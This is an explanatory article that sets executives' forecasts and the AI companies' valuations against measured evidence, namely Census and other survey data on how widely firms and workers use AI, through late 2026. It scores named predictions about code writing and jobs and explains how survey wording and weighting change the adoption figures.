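# AI hype, measured adoption and the expectations behind AI valuations

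## From promise to share price: what is being compared

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have forecast fast progress and large effects on jobs, and investors have priced those companies for years of rapid growth. Meanwhile, economists and statistical agencies have collected evidence on how many firms use AI and what they gain from it. Much of the argument about "AI hype" is about how to compare those forecasts and prices with that evidence. Hype here means public claims about a technology that go beyond what the evidence supports at the time, whether or not they later prove true.

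A capable AI model cannot be counted on to bring widespread use, nor can use be counted on to bring output, profit and a sound share price, so the following facts from late 2026 do not contradict one another. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Yet US unemployment was 4% in November, as Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported, and only about a quarter of US firms tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

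### Five links

Five separate things connect a laboratory result to a share price: what models can do, who uses them, what that use adds to output, who keeps the profit, and what investors pay for it. Each has its own kind of evidence and its own vocabulary.

Researchers judge models' abilities mostly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, separates invention from innovation and diffusion. Invention produces methods, such as large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code). Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with a model inside it. Diffusion begins when individuals use that editor to build simple apps and continues until, much later, people and organisations adapt what they do.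 Narayanan stresses a "big gap between models and products". A buyer cannot tell from a model's test scores whether the product is useful.

Adoption, the basic measure of use, is the share of firms or people who report using AI, whatever the amount. Intensity of use is how much those adopters use it, in hours, tasks or spending. Adoption figures depend heavily on who does the counting and how. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the turn of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) put the share of businesses paying for an AI product above one half in September 2026, when the Census survey gave 23.8%. AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or speed up. It doesn't measure use, though people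 often quote it as if it did, and a bookkeeper can be highly exposed without ever having used a chatbot.

Productivity means output per hour worked, while total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, including labour and capital. In an AI boom, a firm that buys a lot of computing equipment may raise its productivity without raising its total factor productivity, because it is also using more capital.

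Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. Young companies that grow fast tend to quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $2 billion last month can therefore report annualised revenue of $24 billion, even if it has never taken in that much in a year. The large item on the cost side is capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. The sale is real, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer who found the money elsewhere.

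A valuation is the total value of a company implied by its share price or its latest funding round. A share is a claim on future profits, so investors convert future money into today's value using a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At 10% a year, $110 due in twelve months is worth $100 now. In a reverse valuation, analysts start from the share price and work out the growth and profit needed to justify it. A bubble is a period when prices are well above what a reasonable forecast of future profits supports.

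A bakery shows how the chain from a product's promise to its maker's share price can break at any point. Suppose a manufacturer brings out an oven that works perfectly and bakes a loaf in half the time. Many bakers will keep their old ovens because they have already paid for them and the new one needs different wiring. For a baker who buys it, baking takes one hour of a five-hour night shift, so the oven saves her thirty minutes, a tenth of the shift. Kneading, shaping and delivery take as long as before. If she spends the half hour waiting for dough to rise, she gains nothing. If she reorganises the shift and bakes more bread, most of the gain still goes to customers once every bakery in town has the same oven and they compete on price. The manufacturer may not keep much either if a rival sells a close copy. Even if the manufacturer's sales rise by half this year, which would be excellent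 for an oven company, an investor who bought its shares expecting sales to double can lose money.

### Three gaps that people confuse

When a commentator writes that AI has "fallen short", the shortfall may be any of three quite different things.

The expectation gap is the difference between what someone forecast for a date and what others measured at that date. For example, TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared the AI use businesses told the Census Bureau they expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25%, and it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, the gap had nearly closed, with a little over 20% expecting to be using AI within six months and just over 21% doing so. Six months is a short horizon and a firm's own plans are easy to predict, so these results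 don't show how well executives forecast the arrival of machines that replace office workers. They do show that an expectation gap applies to a particular date and can shrink.

There is also a gap between adoption and productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, while nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Light use may explain this. Executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and a firm whose managers occasionally ask a chatbot questions counts as an adopter just as much as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. High adoption with low intensity is a poor reason to expect much extra output. AI washing, which is overstating AI's role in a product or a business decision, can also distort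 the comparison by making the technology's effect look larger than it is, as when a company blames AI for a layoff it had planned anyway.

The last gap, between price and profit, concerns only investors. Anthropic's valuation touched $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and ended the day at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Claude and its customers cannot have changed enough in an afternoon to explain a fall of about a quarter of a trillion dollars. The economics blog Conversable Economist repeats an old saying about the 1990s, that the boom in dot-com shares was a bubble but "the Internet was not a bubble". Shares in today's leading AI companies could likewise fall a long way while the use of AI in producing goods and services keeps rising. The blog acknowledges that share prices and AI use are not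 completely separate, because falling share prices make it more expensive for firms to raise the money they need to build.

Mixing these up leads to bad inferences in both directions. After OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest surged in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this reaction strange and ask how reliable people's evidence can have been if a single product update changed their view of AI's whole trajectory. Their argument was about how organisations take up technology, and a weak model release has little bearing on that. Likewise, a model's proof of a famous conjecture is excellent evidence of what models can do but very weak evidence about next year's productivity figures.

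### Three readings of the same evidence

People who look at these facts together mostly arrive at one of three accounts.

The first view is that AI is oversold and overpriced. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that all the developers use similar techniques and data, so nobody has much of a technical moat (an advantage that rivals cannot copy). The result, he argues, is price wars and profits that "remain elusive". On this account, models may well improve, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going into them.

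Others hold that the benefits are real but slow to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity, the car and the internet. As O'Reilly summarises their case, the pace of adoption sets the pace of change, and economic, social and infrastructure factors slow adoption no matter how quickly new inventions appear.

The remaining account is that the transformation is already under way and the statistics lag behind it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepts that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness and that diffusion meets obstacles, but says that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Conversable Economist explains that a lag could arise because people spend several years learning a technology and developing uses for it, with no visible effect on national statistics, before some of those uses catch on widely.

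The blog's own verdict in late 2025 was that the take-off had not yet happened. That is consistent with both slow benefits and late statistics, since either would leave little sign of AI in today's national data. The two accounts differ on how soon that will change and by how much, which today's data cannot easily settle. Shares could be overpriced under either account. If useful effects take twenty years to arrive and investors have paid prices that assume five, the shares are too expensive even though the technology is real.

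### From ChatGPT to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and business adoption of AI jumped afterwards, according to St. Louis Fed figures. By August 2023, Marcus was asking whether generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, would turn out to be a financial dud. A month later the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI, and 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) tracks that share from then on.

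Share prices moved much faster than that, in both directions. In January 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek matched models that had cost far more to develop, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion, in a day. By July Nvidia was the first company worth $4 trillion, and in October, two months after GPT-5 came out, it passed $5 trillion.

In November 2025 the national figure for measured AI adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question had covered AI "in producing goods or services" and now covered AI "in any business function". Joining the old series to the new one therefore shows a boom that did not occur. Adoption itself has risen gradually since then, and the figure reached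 25% by the start of November 2026.

South Korea's main share index fell 44% in forty days in the summer of 2026, led by two makers of memory chips for AI, and an index of Chinese technology shares fell 40% between July and late October. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, in which a record net 38% said that companies were investing too much in AI (the share who said so minus the share who thought the opposite). Just over half expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. On 16 November, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped, partly because Nvidia, which had financed many AI companies, looked likely to pull back.

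Anthropic went ahead with its listing three days later. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest such sale on record. Nvidia's value had by then fallen to $3.6 trillion, ABC News reported. On 20 November the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, stood 10% below its record, and by the 24th Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 4 December, the day the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that US payrolls had unexpectedly shrunk by 6,000 in November, the shares rose almost 11% and closed at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

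## What AI executives predicted and what happened

Measuring an expectation gap requires a dated forecast. Many of the best-known AI forecasts come from a few executives' interviews, where the wording is loose and the deadline is often a range, so the scoring rules have to come first.

### How to score a forecast

A scorer needs the forecaster's exact words, the date of the prediction, the deadline and a measurable outcome. The scorer can then mark the prediction as met, met late, missed or not yet due. If the forecaster gives a range, such as three to six months, the fair deadline is the end of that range.

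Exact wording matters because forecasts become more extreme as people repeat them. Early in 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, talked to the Financial Times about people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants. He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months (The Decoder, *Microsoft AI CEO*). Fortune (2026) turned this into 18 months until people with law and business degrees "are out of luck". By May, a columnist at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) was describing a forecast that AI would completely absorb white-collar jobs. These later versions are different forecasts and harder to meet, because an accountant may still have a job when software does most of her tasks.

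Hedges get lost too. Strictly speaking, a forecast that something "may" or "could" happen can never turn out false. Excluding all such forecasts would exempt most executives from scrutiny, so it is better to score the event they described and note the hedge alongside the score.

The choice of which forecasts to score can distort the record more than any of this. Suppose an executive makes twenty forecasts and gets ten right. If journalists remember only the five most embarrassing failures, the record looks like none out of five. People forget correct forecasts because events seem obvious once they have happened. The UTS columnist was puzzled that the business press ran Suleyman's February forecast again in May.

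The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated how far AI's capabilities would advance. Its author warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-range forecasts are more likely to expect something impressive.

Measuring how often forecasts come true requires a complete list of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten forecasts and grades all of them in the next. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The famous forecasts in the table below are far from a complete list, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate for executives, but they show which kinds of claim came true and how late.

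| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI will do better than radiologists | November 2016 | November 2021 | Hospitals still compete to hire radiologists | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | December 2025 | True of some programming teams by the deadline, but not of companies in general | Missed |
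| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Met late, at one company |
| Dario Amodei: AI will match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work | March 2025 | March 2029 | Famous proofs, but people still direct most work | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei: AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2030 | US unemployment at 4% | Not yet due |
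| Mustafa Suleyman: AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February 2026 | August 2027 | Far off in most offices | Not yet due |

### Ninety percent of the code

The best-documented forecast is about coding. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

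Amodei didn't say whether he meant all the world's code or only Anthropic's, or what counts as code. Programmers write a lot of code that they run once and throw away, and a smaller amount that they merge, or add to the shared code base that colleagues and products rely on.

People who repeat Amodei's forecast usually leave out the rest of his answer, which was mild about programmers' jobs in the short run. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as those parts needed a person. He said AI would take over the remaining "little islands" of human work only "eventually".

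When the deadline came, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked him to confirm this, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, investigated the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and more like 50% across the company. Counting all useful code, including scripts run only once, would bring the share closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way. The forecast missed its deadline even if Amodei meant only Anthropic.

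Greenblatt takes Amodei's "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months. Anyone who gives 65% should be wrong about one time in three, so a single miss is only mild evidence of poor judgement. Forecasters often compare two people by the probability each gave to what happened. By Greenblatt's reading, Amodei gave a miss 35%. Someone who gave it 80% would score log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, better, where one bit means having put twice as much probability on the actual outcome. Greenblatt, who had expected a miss, thinks he earned a little over one bit. He was more worried that Amodei wouldn't plainly admit the miss than about the miss itself.

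In January 2026 Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Across the company, Claude's share of merged code rose from single digits when Claude Code came out in February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions, as Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The forecast was therefore up to a year late at the company best placed to fulfil it. Greenblatt's own revised guess, of 9 to 15 months from March 2025, was about right or slightly too early.

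No such count exists for code in the wider world. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the forecast, allows that AI may well have generated 90% or more of the lines written that day. It still calls Amodei's remarks "facile", because people were using AI to build programs that nobody would have written otherwise. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand while AI adds 9,000 lines of new tools, AI's share reaches 90% without replacing any of the code people write.

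Anthropic reported in its prospectus that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, their share would be about 2%, and Claude's would be nearer 98% than 90%. Claude's share may be that high, or the two figures may count different things. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes.

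A 45-fold increase in an engineer's code overstates the increase in productivity. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to infer the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers from the growth in their code. Using standard economic formulas for how far one input can substitute for another, it estimated a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.9 times. It also argued that new code may be worth less than old code, because AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and some AI-written code is low-stakes, with perhaps 5% to 20% of the value of normal code.

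Even where AI writes most of the code, people still direct much of the work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In September 2026, when Claude's share of the code passed 90%, ABC Color reported in *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* that Claude was independently doing 26% of the tasks involved in developing new models, up from about zero in February.

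### Forecasts about jobs

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in the magazine Works in Progress, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Software had by then matched specialists at spotting certain conditions on certain scans, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. The forecast missed its five-year deadline, and the ten-year period ended in November 2026.

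In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar jump from what AI can do to its use at work. He wrote that 2025 "may" bring the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". One useful agent at one firm would fulfil the first part of that prediction, so only the second part, about company output, is a proper test.

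A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents had not done so. OpenAI's product chief had promised agents that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He grants that coding agents had become impressive. It is fair to say that agents had joined the workforce at Anthropic, where Cherny had stopped writing code by the end of the year. But Altman's forecast was wrong about companies in general, since most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity at their own firm.

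In his most quoted forecast, Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The five-year period ends in 2030. Unemployment is easy to check, and the first year has passed without any such jump. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check because government statistics classify jobs by occupation and industry, with no standard category for "entry-level white-collar". Two people could therefore disagree in 2030 about whether it came true.

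*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers Amodei's later statements. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. He sounded much calmer in May, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises when it gets cheaper. In June he was gloomy again, suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

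The May and June positions match the two stages he described in March 2025, in which AI first makes people more productive and later takes over the work still left to them. His apparent timeline for the second stage keeps changing. The May position also depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers want about ten times as much of the work. That is plausible for software, where people keep finding new things to build, but much less so for payroll processing.

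Amodei's deadline may also be moving later. On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that Amodei had warned AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers in the next five years. Counted from that day, five years ends in November 2031, eighteen months after his original deadline of May 2030. A scorer should hold Amodei to the original deadline and record the newer warning as a separate forecast. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Both men could be right, because Amodei's original deadline falls almost three years after McCrory's forecast ends.

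Suleyman's forecast has a much earlier deadline. ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026) dates the interview to 11 February 2026, so the forecast window runs from 11 February to 11 August 2027. He predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks and that it would fully automate most of them. The first prediction could come true without the second if firms kept paying people to do work that models could do. The automation prediction seems likely to be wrong. Even at Anthropic, where staff build the tools and have strong reasons to use them, Claude was doing only about a quarter of model-development work by itself more than a third of the way through Suleyman's 18 months. That share had risen from zero in about half a year, so Anthropic might pass one half by August 2027, but the average law firm or accounting practice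 seems unlikely to do so by then.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics' predictions should be judged the same way. In November 2024, Gary Marcus wrote in a post titled *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns* that large language models were no longer improving much as developers made them bigger. In August 2025, just after the disappointing release of GPT-5, Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Neither gave a deadline, but both led readers to expect only modest improvement in the next year or two.

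That isn't what happened. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Progress was just as sharp on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose puzzles people can solve without special training. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

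The prediction that progress would stall was therefore wrong by a wide margin. Marcus could argue that he was writing about the returns from making models bigger, whereas today's systems also rely on other methods, such as training models to reason at length. Under that reading, his original sentence may be correct, but it is much less useful to anyone who wanted to know whether AI would keep improving.

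Marcus did better on a question closer to Altman's. In a list of predictions for 2025, he wrote that companies would hype agents all year while the agents stayed unreliable outside narrow uses. Coding was a larger use than "narrow" suggests, but the prediction otherwise described the year well, and the verdict is met. He also told Newport that the language models underneath such agents would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised. Because that claim has no deadline, later events could refute it but not confirm it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told an interviewer that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent rather than the year. Nobody can score that prediction until the mid-2030s.

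### Are capability forecasts more reliable?

The sceptics misjudged what models would be able to do, while the executives misjudged how soon AI would change other people's companies. This suggests that forecasts of capability have been more accurate than forecasts of economic effect. Amodei sees his own record similarly. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two".

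Capability forecasts can also run ahead of events. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had AI speeding up its own development within about two years and included many specific numbers. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on those measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, or about eight months of predicted progress per year.

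The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, fit the pattern less well. In December 2024 she answered a forecasting survey on the coming year, with five questions about benchmarks and one about AI companies' revenue. When she graded her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the survey's only economic measure.

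The pattern still holds if "economic effect" means jobs and output across the economy. AI companies earn revenue as soon as customers start paying for a tool, but jobs and output change only when firms reorganise their work around it, which takes much longer. The evidence is thin even for this narrower version, because only two of the forecasts about work in the table have come due.

Amodei's coding forecast was about how much code AI would write, which depends on programmers handing over the work as well as on how good the models are. Anthropic's programmers had early access to the best tools, understood them unusually well and worked for a company that wanted the forecast to come true. They still took up to a year longer than he predicted. Insurers and hospitals have none of these advantages, so AI will probably take at least a year longer to transform workplaces like these than executives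 predict.

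## Surveys of how many firms and workers use AI

Researchers mostly rely on surveys to measure how widely workplaces use AI. Estimates from US surveys around the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%, depending on who replied, how the question defined AI use and whether the researchers counted firms or workers.

### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The main official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses with at least one employee, from almost every industry except farming and government. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets it once every twelve weeks.

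Firms report whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The two-week window makes the first question easy to answer from memory, but it misses occasional users. A landscaping firm that uses a chatbot only to rewrite its price list every January would count as a user in just one of the year's 26 two-week periods.

Taking part is voluntary, and about one firm in ten responds. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports about 117,000 responses over twelve weeks in the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI. The Bureau weights the answers by state, industry and size to correct for the firms that don't reply. If small builders in Ohio reply less often than other firms, each of their replies counts for more.

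Weighting of this kind can't correct for a difference in AI use itself between firms that reply and firms that don't. Suppose 20% of firms use AI, and 12% of users reply to the survey but only 9.5% of non-users do. The overall response rate is then 10%, and 24% of the replies come from AI users, so the survey puts adoption four points too high. If AI users are busier than other firms and reply less often, the survey puts adoption too low. The Bureau has no direct measure of such errors.

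Readings also fluctuate because a different panel answers each time. In Kent Applied's table of the results, AI use fell from 18.9% in the two weeks ending 25 January 2026 to 17.5% in the next two. The second panel had reported 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, so the apparent fall was mostly due to the change of panel. Averaging six consecutive readings, which covers all six panels, removes most of this noise.

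### Two changes of wording

On 17 November 2025, the Bureau switched from asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to asking whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". Some firms therefore became counted as users without changing how they used AI. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI would count under both questions, while a furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements would count only under the new one.

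The new wording had a large effect. Goldschlag, of the research group Economic Innovation Group, compares 10% of firms using AI in September 2025 under the old question with 17.3% in November under the new one. Probably little of that 7.3-point jump was real growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board, found that use had risen 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, use would have grown by less than one point in the two months between the readings, so the wording would explain roughly nine-tenths of the jump. Under the new question, use took nearly eleven months to rise another 7.3 points, reaching 24.6% in early October 2026.

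The breakdown by industry supports the same conclusion. Allen found that when the question changed, measured use rose by 159% in manufacturing, from under 5% of firms to about 12%, and by 47% in professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting. Few factories can have started using AI in those weeks. A more likely explanation is that many already used it for office work, which the old question didn't cover. In consulting, office work is also the service clients pay for, so the old question already covered it.

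In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a misleading chart based on the narrow question. Titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", it showed that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Under the broader question, about 30% of these firms reported using AI by February 2026, and about 40% by October. The 2025 dip may have been real or noise, but no lasting decline followed.

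The question changed again on 19 October 2026. An executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the Bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that the term used to be AI. It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with business uses, such as marketing, coding and customer service. The first two readings under this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%. The second covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026 and is the most recent in Kent Applied's table.

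That is close to the 24.6% from before the change, but two opposite effects could have offset each other. Familiar examples may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, while the unfamiliar name may confuse them. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that a larger share of firms gave that answer after the rewording. A firm that uses AI but answers "do not know" lowers the measured adoption rate.

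### Counting firms, jobs or people

Allen compared the Census survey with two others from late 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty got answers from 1,032 executives about their firms' use of seven kinds of AI, including robotics, image processing and text generation. Each quarter, the Real-Time Population Survey asks roughly 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job. The table also includes the Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

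| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | One person per business | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | One person per business | As above | Firms with 32% of jobs |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | Firms with 78% of jobs |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, language models only | Executives | Generating text with a large language model | Firms with 54% of jobs |
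| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for their own job | 41% of workers |

The measured rate of AI adoption depends on what is counted. For example, a town might have nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 200, and only the large firm uses AI. The adoption rate is 10% if every firm counts equally, but 69% if firms are weighted by employment, because the large firm employs 200 of the town's 290 workers. If 80 people at that firm use AI in their work, 28% of the town's workers use it. All three figures are correct, so a journalist could honestly describe AI in this town as rare or as widespread.

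The United States is much like this town. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only about 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56%. The largest firms also use AI the most. Before the Census Bureau published its employment-weighted figure, Allen judged that the surveys probably disagree mainly because they use different samples and count different units.

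The later figure suggests that weighting explains less than he thought. Weighting raises the Census result from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%. The two surveys covered nearly the same months, so the other 46 points must have other causes. A list of seven technologies prompts people to count a warehouse robot or a fraud filter that they might not otherwise think of as AI. Executives may also know more about their firms' technology than the people who fill in the Census form, 10–11% of whom answered "do not know" in late 2025. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would raise the executives' figure.

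The workers' figure is also hard to reconcile with the Census results. In the winter questionnaire, 23% of firms, with 41% of jobs, said that their workers used AI for tasks. If 41% of workers use generative AI and only firms with 41% of jobs have any such workers, then every employee at those firms must use it, which can't be right. The Census sample leaves out government, but that difference in coverage seems unlikely to explain so large a mismatch. Either many firms don't know what their staff are doing or the population survey overstates use.

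The population survey may overstate AI use because it recruits from a commercial online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than most people. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) defend the survey by comparing its results with other sources. It closely matches government surveys on hours, earnings and working from home, and its estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that recruited people by random postal address. Underreporting by firms is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the mismatch.

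Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of US businesses that use AI, and the population survey for the share of workers who do. He treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of people who have access to AI tools at work. None of these is the right number for "AI adoption" in general, so any comparison over time has to use the same survey and wording.

### How much people use it

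Most workers who use generative AI for their job do not use it every day. In the population survey for November 2025, 41% of workers used it for their job, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day. The daily share had grown by about a third in a year, roughly as fast as the overall share, so there was no clear sign that the typical user was using it more often.

In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed each worker up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which of those involved generative AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. Even people doing nearly the same work often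 differed in whether they used AI.

These results also cast doubt on AI exposure as a stand-in for use. Bick and colleagues tested several well-known exposure scores and found that they accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Workers in occupations that let them decide how to do their work tended to use it more than predicted.

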